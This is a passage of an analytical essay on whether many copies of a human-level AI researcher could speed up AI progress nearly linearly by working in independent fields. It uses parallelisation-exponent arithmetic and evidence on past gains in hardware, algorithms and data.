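# Does AI progress beyond human level parallelise when it needs insights in many independent fields?

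## The argument and the ideas it uses

AI research has so far depended on a limited supply of trained people. Once an AI system can do that research as well as they can, its owner can run many copies of it at once to develop better AI. Forecasters want to know how much this would speed up progress, because it affects the chance of an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI progress accelerates because better AI does more of the research that improves AI. A thousand capable researchers may not get a thousand times as much done as one, since research often builds on earlier results, and people who work on the same problem repeat each other's work and spend time coordinating.

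One argument for a very large speedup starts from the many ways to improve AI, which could include advances in computer architecture, chip materials, physics and training methods. If going beyond human level takes separate insights in many fields, copies of an AI can divide the fields among themselves, work with little contact, and speed up progress almost in proportion to their number. The argument has no standard version, though writers have defended or attacked individual parts of it.

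"Human level" can mean several things. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for one that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. Its rough illustration of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The median person cannot do AI research, so the argument about many fields starts somewhat above that definition of AGI, with systems that match human researchers.

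### Instances, and why they are cheap to add

An *instance* is one running copy of an AI model. Each instance works on its own task and has its own context, which is the text and other data it works from. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that developers set by training. Two instances of one model have the same weights and differ only in their contexts.

A developer pays the high cost of training a frontier model once, whereas a society has to pay to raise and educate each additional human researcher, and wait years for the result. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, notes that a child usually needs two to three decades before it can do productive work, and that raising one in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years. Copying a digital mind costs nothing beyond access to the hardware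 that runs it. The economist Philip Trammell points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that new instances can begin with identical weights and contexts, and can share code and experiment logs, without years of education or onboarding. An owner could train one instance as a specialist in, say, chip packaging, run as many copies as the work requires, and halt them afterwards without losing anything.

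Genewein and colleagues compare how fast human and AI research workforces can grow. They cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors that keeping up Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power per chip, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. The human workforce took decades to grow that much, but the owner of an AI researcher could start about 20 times as many instances within hours by taking computers off other jobs, or within weeks by installing new ones. For the world as a whole, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that human research effort is growing by under 5% a year and the total cognitive labour of AI systems more than 500 times as fast. Both comparisons cover only the thinking part of research. Instances also need computers and laboratories for their experiments, and copying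 an AI does not provide more of these.

People already use instances for AI research. In the November 2026 revision of their report, Genewein and colleagues list AI-assisted chip design, automatic tuning of training settings, and AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to search for better programs and has discovered new algorithms. Current models also speed up the coding that research requires. Genewein and colleagues class all this as a weak form of AI improving AI, because people are still involved. Work has also begun on using many instances together. Trammell points to the agent teams that the AI company Anthropic has developed, which let a single research project make productive use of more computing power at once.

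### Speedup and serial steps

The *speedup* from using many instances is the time one instance would need for a body of work, divided by the time the many instances need for it. If one instance would take 1,000 days and 100 instances take 12.5 days, the speedup is 80. A speedup is *near-linear* when it grows almost in proportion to the number of instances, even if it is smaller than that number. In this example, doubling the instances to 200 would then give a speedup close to 160.

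Trammell observes that doubling the inputs to research may not double its output. A manufacturer with twice the workers, machines and land can always get at least twice the output by doing the same thing twice, but two research teams that write the same paper have in effect produced one paper. Extra researchers speed up research only to the extent that someone can divide it into different useful tasks, have people or AI instances do these tasks at the same time, and recombine the results.

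Some work cannot be divided among instances. A *serial step* is one that must wait for an earlier step and that more instances cannot shorten, such as a training run whose design depends on the outcome of the previous run. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 days consist of serial steps and the other 950 divide perfectly. A hundred instances then need 59.5 days, a speedup of about 17. A thousand instances need just under 51 days, a speedup of less than 20, and no number of instances can reach 20. Although only a twentieth of the work is serial, the tenfold increase in instances saves less than nine days.

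Adding instances differs in this respect from running each one faster. Sotala calls these parallel and serial power. A mind with twice the serial power of a human brain thinks twice as many thoughts in the same time. A faster instance finishes a long chain of reasoning sooner even if the chain can't be divided. The argument about many fields is about adding instances, so anyone making it has to explain why serial steps would not limit progress.

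### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument is as follows.

1. Gains beyond human level need many separate insights.
2. These insights lie in *independent fields*, i.e., bodies of research in which work can proceed without waiting for results from the others.
3. Instances that work in different fields need little communication with each other.
4. Therefore, the speedup is near-linear in the number of instances.

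Suppose that better AI requires one insight in each of 200 fields, and that each insight would take one AI instance a year. A single instance would need 200 years to find them all, but 200 instances working on one field each would need only a year, plus the time it takes to combine their results. This holds even if the work within each field has to be done step by step, because the instances work on all 200 fields at the same time.

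Premise 1, that the insights are many, and premise 2, that they lie in independent fields, are empirical claims. Testing them means asking where gains in AI have come from and where further gains are likely to come from. If most come from a few closely linked areas, such as training methods and the software around them, there is little work to divide. Fields that look separate can also depend on each other. For example, a chip designer may be unable to settle a layout until a materials scientist has established how a new material behaves.

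Whether instances need little communication (premise 3) depends partly on *integration*, the work of combining results from several fields into one working system. Even if the fields are independent during the research, instances can still need to communicate a great deal at the end. However, the premise may be stronger than the conclusion requires. Genewein and colleagues expect groups of AI systems to communicate at very high bandwidth, and if communication is fast enough, instances can communicate a lot without losing much time.

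Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow without further assumptions. In the simple case, there is one instance per field. With 2,000 instances and 200 fields, ten instances work in each field, and the result depends on how much faster ten researchers progress than one, which the parallelisation exponent (λ) measures. Fields may also differ in how long they take. If 199 insights need a year and the last needs a decade of experiments, any system that requires all 200 will take a decade. The conclusion therefore depends on how the speedup changes with the number of fields, how much extra instances add within a field, and how much of the work consists of steps that more instances cannot shorten. Researchers can test some of this directly by giving teams of AI agents a shared task. The number of instances will probably also change, and a speedup that is near-linear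 at a thousand instances may be far from linear at a hundred million.

Genewein and colleagues come fairly close to the conclusion when they write that capability might grow linearly, or faster than linearly, with the size, complexity and speed of organised collaboration. But they do not base this on the fields being independent, and they leave open whether groups of agents can effectively take on most research and development or only a narrow set of tasks.

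### The opposing intuition

Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute presented a contrary intuition in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), a talk at a computing and philosophy conference in Munich. Sandberg wrote in his summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), that 10,000 people researching for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people researching the same thing for ten years. Both groups put in 10,000 person-years, so they would make equal progress if research sped up in proportion to the number of researchers.

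Shulman and Sandberg gave two reasons. The first was that the algorithmic inventions AI needs are very rare, and depend on insights or efforts that do not scale with the number of researchers. The second was that researchers must design and run experiments, then wait for the results before they can move on. As evidence, they pointed out that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically.

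That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a billionfold gain in hardware and a gain in intelligence have no common scale, and most computer scientists were not working on AI. Progress may also have been disappointing because each advance was harder than the one before. Trammell warns that researchers who want to measure the returns to parallel effort have to separate them from this growing difficulty. The comparison of 10,000 people with 1,000 remains plausible, but it is more a judgement about how research works than a finding.

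Both groups in the comparison also research "the same thing". This matters because someone who believes in many independent fields can accept the intuition for a single field and reply that the extra 9,000 people should have been working on others. The disagreement is then about whether there are enough other fields to work on.

The intuition was part of a larger argument about timing, which depends mainly on surplus hardware. If hardware is what holds AI back, the first human-level system will need about as much computing power as its builders can afford. They will have little left over for more copies, and an intelligence explosion will at first go only as fast as hardware grows. If missing insights hold AI back instead, hardware keeps improving while researchers search for them, and by the time they succeed they have far more of it than one human-level system needs. Sandberg called this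 surplus a "hardware overhang". The builders could use it to run many copies at once, or faster or larger versions, which could set off a rapid and sharp explosion. His summary takes its title from the conclusion that an AI that arrives early should bring a gentler transition than one that arrives late.

The two halves of this view are in some tension. If 9,000 more people could not speed up a rare insight, it is unclear why 9,000 more copies would. Surplus hardware most clearly avoids this problem when its owner uses it to run minds faster or to run more capable ones, since more copies of the same mind would wait just as long for rare insights and for experiments. Copies alone would produce the sharp explosion only if research is easier to divide among workers after human level than before it, which is close to the claim in the argument about many fields.

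Present-day AI has also made the two cases less distinct. Training a large model takes far more computation than running one instance of it, so a developer that needs all its hardware for training can run a great many instances as soon as training ends. Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), expect that shortly after AI can automate AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. On that view, there will be a surplus of copies whether AI comes early or late.

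### How many instances

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the scale with *effective compute*, a measure that combines better hardware, growing investment and more efficient algorithms. They estimate that these increase effective compute each year by factors of about 1.5, 2.5 and 3, which multiply to 11.25, or roughly tenfold. A developer that can run 1,000 human-level instances at the start could then run 10,000 after one year and 100 million after five. Or it could run 1 million after five years, each 100 times as fast.

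These figures are sensitive to the growth rate. The factor of 2.5 for investment assumes that spending keeps rising. At constant spending, the number of instances grows 4.5-fold a year, so 1,000 become about 1.8 million after five years instead of 100 million. MacAskill and Moorhouse, whom Genewein and colleagues cite, estimate that the AI population could grow about 25-fold a year, which would give nearly 10 billion over the same period.

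The illustration also assumes that all the growth goes into running more copies of the same system, but developers would surely use part of it to build better systems. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective compute might mean 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. That would turn 30,000 copies at the level of top experts into 30 million superhuman ones.

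Even the lower figures for the number of AI instances far exceed any plausible number of research fields. If AI progress depends on 200 independent fields, 1.8 million instances would mean 9,000 per field, and 100 million would mean 500,000 per field. Giving each field its own instance accounts for only a factor of 200 in the speedup. The rest has to come from many instances working in the same field.

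## How the speedup depends on the number of fields

A short formula gives the speedup from the number of fields and how much extra instances help within each one. The calculations below are original unless a source is cited. They assume that communication, integration and serial steps take no time, so they give upper limits on the speedup.

### The parallelisation exponent

Economists often describe research with an equation for how fast a technology improves. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI:

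rate of improvement = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here R is research effort, A is the level of technology so far, and δ is a constant. The exponent β reflects ideas getting harder to find as the technology advances. The *parallelisation exponent*, λ, describes how much progress speeds up when more people or AI instances work at the same time. N equal researchers in one field progress N^λ times as fast as one. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, twice as many are only 1.41 times as fast, and it takes four times as many to double the pace. If λ is 0, extra researchers don't speed up progress at all.

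λ describes the diminishing returns from enlarging a group at a given moment, and β describes the diminishing returns to research over time. The calculations here assume each insight takes a fixed amount of work, so only λ affects them.

Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call the duplication that keeps λ below 1 the "stepping on toes" effect. Two researchers may independently discover the same improvement in inkjet printing, or several firms may race to patent the same chip. Instances with a single owner have no reason to race each other for patents, but they can still duplicate work by accident. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, call the same effect a parallelization penalty.

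Nobody knows the value of λ for AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.75, which means that 100 times the effort makes research about 30 times as fast. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses 0.6 but notes that good evidence is lacking. Most of the examples below use 0.5 to keep the arithmetic simple.

A single exponent is also unlikely to hold for every number of researchers. With a λ of 0.4, going from 100 researchers to 1,000 would make progress 2.5 times as fast, which is believable. But 1,000 researchers would achieve only as much as one researcher working at 16 times normal speed, which seems too little. If the first few researchers in a field add more than later ones do, the formula understates the speedup over one researcher. It may overstate the speedup for very large numbers of researchers, because it implies that each doubling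 speeds up progress by the same proportion, which Trammell considers implausible.

### Equal fields

Suppose that better AI needs one insight in each of K independent fields, and that each insight would take one instance a year.

1. One instance, working through the fields in turn, needs K years.
2. N instances, divided evenly, put N/K instances in each field.
3. Each field then progresses (N/K)^λ times as fast as it would with one instance, so it takes 1/(N/K)^λ years. The fields progress at the same time, so this is also how long the whole project takes.
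4. The speedup is K years divided by that time, or K × (N/K)^λ, which simplifies to **K^(1−λ) × N^λ**.

The formula applies when there are at least as many instances as fields. With fewer, each instance takes several fields in turn, and the speedup is simply N if the fields divide evenly. For 1,000 instances, the formula gives these speedups:

| Number of fields | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
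| 1 | 6 | 32 | 178 |
| 10 | 32 | 100 | 316 |
| 100 | 178 | 316 | 562 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If λ were 1, every entry would be 1,000, because ten instances in one field would achieve as much as one instance in each of ten fields. The number of fields matters only because extra instances in the same field get in each other's way, and it matters more the lower λ is. The argument about many fields is therefore unnecessary if research within a field divides easily, but if it divides badly, a speedup close to linear requires a very large number of fields.

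The speedup is linear only until each field has one instance. After that, the gain from adding instances depends on λ. With 200 fields and a λ of 0.5, 200 instances give a speedup of 200, but 20,000 give only 2,000. The speedup would be about 19,000 with 1.8 million instances and about 141,000 with 100 million, or one seven-hundredth of the number of instances. These are still enormous speedups, so the argument can be right that progress would be very fast even if it is wrong that the speedup is nearly linear.

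The speedup can stay linear for longer if the number of fields grows with the number of instances. If the two grow in proportion, each field keeps the same number of instances, and doubling the instances doubles the speedup. If the number of fields grows only as the square root of the number of instances, and λ is 0.5, the speedup grows as N^0.75. This makes estimates from whole economies or industries harder to use. An economy-wide exponent of 0.75 could mean that research within a field divides fairly well, or that it divides badly but new fields kept opening as the number of researchers grew. In the second case, the estimate would be too high for instances working in a fixed set of fields.

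Fields whose results don't depend on each other can still compete for computing power. In the model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, research effort depends equally on cognitive labour and on computing power for experiments, and the total computing power is fixed. If K fields share that total evenly, N instances are K^(1−λ) × N^(λ/2) times as fast as one. With the model's λ of 0.6, 1,000 instances in 1,000 fields would be only about 126 times as fast. That figure is probably too low, because it assumes the single instance can make good use of all the computing power. Still, one instance per field gives a linear speedup only if the computing power for experiments grows too.

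### Unequal fields

Real fields are unlikely to need equal amounts of work. Suppose a project would take one instance 100 days, and its five fields account for 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10 of them. With one instance per field, the project takes 40 days, because the largest field takes that long, so the speedup is 2.5 instead of 5. If each field has one instance and no instance changes fields, the speedup cannot exceed 1 divided by the largest field's share of the work. If that share is a tenth, the speedup cannot exceed 10, even if the rest of the work is split among hundreds of tiny fields.

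Moving instances to the largest field once they finish their own recovers part of the loss. The two instances in the smallest fields can move after ten days, and the other two after 20. If λ is 0.5, the project then takes just under 26 days, a speedup of 3.9. Moving the instances would restore the full speedup of 5 if λ were 1, and would have no effect if λ were 0.

An owner with more instances can give the larger fields extra ones from the start. With 100 instances and a λ of 0.5, the results are as follows:

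| Instances in each field | Speedup |
|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 11.2 |
| 40, 20, 20, 10, 10 | 15.8 |
| 62, 15, 15, 4, 4 | 19.4 |

In the last row, all five fields finish at almost the same time. The largest field has 40% of the work but needs far more than 40% of the instances, because extra instances in one field bring diminishing returns. The best number of instances for each field is proportional to its share of the work raised to the power 1/λ, here the square of its share. Five equal fields would have given a speedup of 22.4, so a good division of instances recovers most of the speedup lost because the fields are unequal. The five unequal fields then give a slightly smaller speedup than four equal ones would.

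The owner can do this only if they know in advance which fields will take longest. Copying makes mistakes easier to correct. An owner who finds that a field is harder than expected can add copies of an instance that already works there, while human specialists can't change fields so easily.

### Luck

Even if fields look equally hard at the start, some insights will take longer to find than others. Suppose an instance's chance of finding its insight in the next week doesn't depend on how long it has already searched. The discovery times then follow an exponential distribution. If the average is a year, about 37% of insights take more than a year and 5% take more than three.

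Suppose also that the project needs every insight, and that each field has one instance that stays there. With ten fields, ten instances are searching at first, so the first discovery comes after a tenth of a year on average. Nine are then still searching, and the next discovery takes another ninth of a year. This continues until one instance is left, which needs a full year on average. The expected total is

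H_K = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K

years, or 2.9 years for ten fields. A single instance would need ten years on average, so the speedup is K/H_K, or about 3.4. For 100 fields it is about 19, and for 1,000 fields about 134. Most of the loss comes from instances that have finished and have nothing to do while a few unlucky fields hold up the rest.

Spreading the idle instances evenly over the unfinished fields helps here too. When λ is 0.5, it raises the speedup from 3.4 to about 6.3 for ten fields, and from 19 to about 54 for 100. As the number of fields grows, the speedup approaches λ × K, which is half the number of instances, so it grows almost linearly with that number. If the instances don't move, the fraction lost to luck keeps growing as fields are added.

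The speedup is larger if the project can do without some of the insights. If any 80 of the 100 were enough, 100 instances that stay in their own fields would take 1.6 years on average, while one instance would take 80. That is a speedup of about 50 instead of 19.

The time needed to find an insight may not follow an exponential distribution. Routine engineering takes a more predictable amount of time, so bad luck would delay it less. Fundamental problems may be worse, since some of them could have no solution, and a project that needs all its insights would then never finish.

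### How the insights combine

How much a slow field matters depends on what the other fields' results are worth without it.

If the gains from different insights multiply, a project can miss one insight and still get most of the benefit. Suppose that each of ten insights makes AI development 20% more efficient. All ten together make it 6.2 times as efficient, and nine make it 5.2 times as efficient. Effective compute grows partly in this way, since the gains from better hardware and better algorithms multiply, and developers can use either without the other. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that overall technological progress depends on the average rate across areas, not on the rate in the slowest ones.

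If the weakest field limits the gains, nine insights may be useless until the tenth is found. Jones and Williams give the example of a computer that controls all the functions of a car engine. The computer is useful only with redesigned engine parts that it can control. The same may be true of a new type of AI chip if it needs a new material, a way to manufacture the chip and software that can run on it.

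There are intermediate cases as well. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses a number called θ to describe how the tasks in a research project combine. It determines what kind of average of the tasks governs progress, and the lower it is, the more the worst-performing tasks hold back the rest. The same averages can describe fields. Suppose that nine of ten equally important fields improve 100-fold and the tenth does not improve at all:

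| Type of average | θ | Overall improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 90-fold |
| Geometric mean (gains multiply) | 0 | 63-fold |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 9-fold |
| Minimum (the weakest field decides) | −∞ | none |

With the harmonic mean, the improvement could never exceed tenfold, however far the other nine fields advanced. Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speedup of a computer system when some of its parts get faster, uses the same average.

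Jones cites a 2019 study that estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. Tadepalli's model of AI research implies a θ of about −0.64 between research tasks. Both figures suggest strong bottlenecks, but neither measures θ between fields that contribute to one AI system. The 2019 estimates come from differences between the people who contributed to research, and a team that lacks one essential skill is probably held back more than an AI developer that has better algorithms but the same chips. Estimating θ between fields would require data on how hardware, materials and software gains have combined in practice.

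In a chain, each insight depends on the previous one. A physicist has to find an effect before an engineer can build a device that uses it, and the device has to exist before anyone can design a computer around it. The N instances can work on only one step at a time, but they can all work on it together, so the speedup is N^λ, the same as for a single field. With 1,000 instances and a λ of 0.5, the speedup is about 32, whether the chain has three steps or 300.

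Many projects would have several chains of insights running in parallel. If 100 insights form ten chains of ten, ten fields are open at any time, and 1,000 instances give a speedup of 100. If all 100 fields were open from the start, the speedup would be 316. The formula should therefore use the number of fields in which instances can usefully work at the same time, which may be much smaller than the total number the project needs.

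Fields can also help each other without either having to wait. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in each research sector feeds into the others. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity, or explosive growth, within six years. Such links make the fields less independent but speed up progress. Only links that force one field to wait for another reduce the speedup from dividing the work.

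### Speedup and speed

A larger speedup does not always bring results sooner. The speedup compares many instances with one instance doing the same work, and a project that needs more insights has more work in it. With equal fields that each take one instance a year, N instances need (K/N)^λ years. For 1,000 instances and a λ of 0.5:

| Insights required | Speedup | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 12 days |
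| 10 | 100 | 37 days |
| 100 | 316 | 115 days |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 year |

The project with the perfect linear speedup takes about 32 times as long as the one with the worst speedup, because it involves 1,000 times as much work. If going beyond human level needs 1,000 insights instead of one, it will take longer, although running many instances keeps the increase far below 1,000-fold.

*Growth Without Scale Effects* (Young, 1995) describes a similar effect in whole economies. In its model, a larger market leads to a greater variety of technologies, each of which needs research to keep improving. Total research can then rise without increasing the economy's growth rate, because the extra effort is spread over more technologies. Similarly, an AI developer that went from 200 instances and 200 required insights to 2,000 of each would have ten times the speedup but finish no earlier.

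More fields bring faster progress in three situations. The first is when they divide a fixed amount of work more finely. A project that would take one instance 1,000 years takes 1,000 instances about 32 years if it all lies in one field, and ten years if it splits evenly into ten. The second is when the fields offer alternative routes to the same goal. If any one of ten insights would be enough, and the discovery times are exponential with an average of a year, ten instances, one on each route, succeed after about five weeks on average. The third is when gains from different fields multiply together and each field keeps producing new ones. A developer with 1,000 instances then improves its AI about three times as fast with ten such fields as with one, because instances spread across fields duplicate less of each other's work.

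The argument about many fields assumes that gains beyond human level *need* many separate insights, and in that case more fields mean a longer wait. Its case for fast progress would be stronger if many fields could each improve AI on their own.

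## Whether further gains come from many independent fields

Past progress is the best evidence on how many fields future gains will need. Computers and AI have improved through several layers of technology: materials and device physics, chip design, software, training algorithms and training data. If every layer has contributed, researchers have had many places to look for improvements. But they could have searched every layer at once only if work in one did not have to wait for results from another.

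### Where gains in computing came from

For more than 50 years, computers became faster mainly because engineers made transistors smaller. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) say that under Moore's law the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years. Fifty years at that rate is 25 doublings, or a factor of about 34 million. They call semiconductor physics and silicon fabrication the "Bottom" of computing, and software, algorithms and hardware the "Top". As miniaturisation approaches its limits, they expect the Top to supply further gains, but unevenly, sporadically and with diminishing returns.

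One kind of progress at the Bottom had already stopped. The National Research Council (2011), a US advisory body, says that decades of exponential performance growth stalled in 2004. Until then, engineers lowered the voltage each time they shrank a transistor, so a chip of a given size used about the same power. But a transistor needs a threshold voltage of at least 200 to 300 millivolts to work well as a switch, and a supply voltage at least three times that. The supply voltage therefore could not fall much below 0.6 to 0.9 volts, and chips that packed in more transistors ran hotter. Manufacturers responded by putting several processor cores on each chip, so programmers had to divide their programs among them.

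A common teaching example shows how much software can add. A simple program in the language Python takes almost six hours to multiply two large matrices. Programmers can speed it up in stages on the same machine:

| Change | Running time (seconds) | Gain from this change |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8-fold |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1-fold |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5-fold |
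| Compiler optimisation | 55 | 3.3-fold |
| Work spread over many cores | 3.0 | 18-fold |
| Better division of that work | 1.3 | 2.3-fold |
| Vector instructions | 0.39 | 3.3-fold |

The last version is more than 50,000 times as fast as the first. It runs at 42% of the chip's theoretical peak, so unless someone finds an algorithm that needs less arithmetic, software can make it at most 2.4 times as fast as it is now. Hardware and software both contributed a great deal, but the largest single gain, from software that spread the work over many cores, was possible only because chip designers had already provided the cores.

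### Where gains in AI came from

The falling cost of training GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI language model, gives a rough idea of how these layers combine in AI. Training it cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced it in 2024 for $672. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* attributes roughly a tenfold saving to cheaper hardware, threefold to better data and better use of it, and a little over twofold to software that makes fuller use of the chips. Some of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four, but the estimate suggests that hardware supplied about half of the improvement on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the gains multiply.

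Researchers disagree about whether progress in algorithms has come from many improvements or a few. Genewein and colleagues attribute it largely to many incremental changes. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) conclude nearly the opposite in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular improvements, then extrapolated the results to 2023 computing budgets.

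Their reconstruction accounts for a gain of about 3,360-fold. Most of it, 352-fold, came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of neural network, with the transformer, which underlies today's language models. Another 3.7-fold came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The other changes they counted added a further 2.6-fold. The two large changes make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and both help more at larger amounts of computation. On this account, much of the apparently steady progress from new ideas came from these two changes having a greater effect as developers used more computation.

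The exact figures are uncertain, because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. If the difference in how LSTMs and transformers scale were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. The two large changes still accounted for most of the gain in those tests.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips, further supports the view that small improvements matter. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) examined 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, the records cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain, so the average record improved on the previous one by less than 5%. They came from changes to model architecture, attention mechanisms (which determine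 how a model relates different parts of a text), optimisers (which adjust the weights during training) and low-level code for the chips. Ideas that METR classed as shallow or moderate, such as adopting a new software library, accounted for 21-fold of the 31-fold gain.

The contest uses a fixed dataset and starts from a transformer, so its rules largely exclude the two changes that mattered most in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues. It still produced a 31-fold gain in under two years, compared with the 2.6-fold gain they found for small changes over a decade. Some of the contest's tricks will not work on larger models, but the gap suggests that the reconstruction's list omits many useful small improvements. Many AI instances could divide the work on such improvements among themselves more easily than the rest of algorithmic progress.

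Better training data may have mattered more than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared progress in models, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with progress in open datasets. The 2019 dataset had about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages that Reddit users linked to. By 2025, datasets drew on scrapes of the whole internet, and developers trained classifiers to select the text that would most improve a model. Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that model work was therefore much less important. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that data quality may explain most software progress. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts more weight on how developers use data, since GPT-2's developers trained on a small dataset many times when a larger one would have worked better.

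If data is the main source of gains, the work may be easy to divide. One group of AI instances can improve medical text while another improves computer code, with little need to communicate. But the gains would then come from many similar tasks within one very productive field, with little need for separate insights in physics or materials science.

### How many fields further gains need

Past gains do not show which insights are still missing. Eth and Davidson of Forethought think better software alone may be enough to make AI far more capable than people. They count everything except hardware as software, including network architectures, training methods, data, prompts, and the scaffolding that lets a model use tools or act as an agent. They estimate that the computing power needed to train or run a language model of a given ability halves about every six months. AI instances could continue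 this work on existing chips, without waiting for new factories.

Recent experience gives this view some support. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI based its o1, o3 and GPT-5 models on the same underlying model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, OpenAI's gains came from one area of software, further training after the initial stage, and especially from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

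If software is enough, the argument about many fields no longer applies to physics, materials science and perhaps chip design. The fields that remain are fewer and share the same models, code and computers. With a λ of 0.5 and 1.8 million instances, reducing the number of fields from 200 to 20 would reduce the speedup from about 19,000 to about 6,000. Some of those fields may also have little left to find. Eth and Davidson cite a study of algorithms in general, which found that nearly half of the types of algorithm had barely become more efficient over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency more than once a year.

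The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects that even fewer insights are missing. In 2025 he argued that superintelligence will come from a new, more brain-like kind of AI instead of from language models. Once this AI can do impressive things that language models cannot, he expects it to need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to become superintelligent. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario by other forecasters in which the same step takes millions of person-years. He expects so little research to be needed mainly because he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core. Billions of people have basically the same kind of brain, and any of them can take up industrial design without someone first adapting their brain to it. Byrnes also expects that once researchers understand the core, the 100,000 or so papers on how the brain works will help them fill in the details quickly.

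A simple core may still take a long time to develop. A 30-page guide could probably explain the main ideas behind language models, but making the models work well took years of research. The first brain-like systems would probably be inefficient, and developers could combine them with language models, so impressive results might come long before the work was finished. Evolution works in small steps, so it must have built the brain through many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. However, engineers who copy a finished design may find that it does nothing until the last essential part is in place.

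If Byrnes is right, premise 1 is false, but progress could still be very fast. Suppose all 30 person-years of work are in one field, λ is 0.5, and each instance works as fast as a person. A thousand instances would finish in about 11 months, and 10,000 in less than four. Their speedups would be about 32 and 100, far from linear, but this would hardly matter with so little work to do.

Other routes to superintelligence involve more fields. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. It predicts that AI will automate software research first and chip production last. If software gains are not enough, developers also need advances in device physics, materials and circuit design to make better chips. If those are not enough either, developers also need better ways to build factories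 and the machines inside them. Each step adds fields but also longer delays, since building a chip factory takes much longer than training a model. The argument about many fields fits chip production best, but that is also where progress has to wait longest for physical work. A later section discusses whether software research can keep accelerating without new chips.

Broad ability may also depend on experience that AI can get only by working in the economy. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI becomes good at what it can practise, and that developers lack the data for it to practise most jobs. The internet contains a great deal of actual computer code, but only descriptions of most other work and advice about it. Being able to learn from fewer examples does not help when there are none. Reed also doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because an isolated developer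 cannot tell whether its AI is really improving, and customers reveal what they want only when they make real choices.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, points to a related sign that models do not yet learn as people do. AI companies buy training environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. If each occupation needs its own practice, there are hundreds of separate areas, and copies of an AI could learn in thousands of workplaces at once. That comes closer to many independent fields than anything in the history of algorithms. But learning would be limited by how many customers use the AI and how long real projects take, so running extra copies in a data centre would not help much. The AI would also mostly learn skills for particular jobs, which may do little to improve AI research.

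Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies to this kind of objection, namely that AI will need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages will slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it from accelerating. Reed's case is also weaker for AI research than for most other jobs, because much of that research is writing code and running experiments, which a developer can do on its own computers.

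### When one field has to wait for another

Premise 2 says that the fields are independent. New types of hardware are a hard case for it. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a future change of approach might use analog computing, which represents numbers as physical quantities such as currents, or neuromorphic chips, whose design imitates the brain. Such a change could take five steps:

1. A materials scientist finds a compound that can hold many different levels of electrical resistance.
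2. A device engineer builds memory cells from it and measures how noisy they are and how fast they wear out.
3. A chip architect uses those measurements to decide how many cells to connect and how often to convert signals to digital form.
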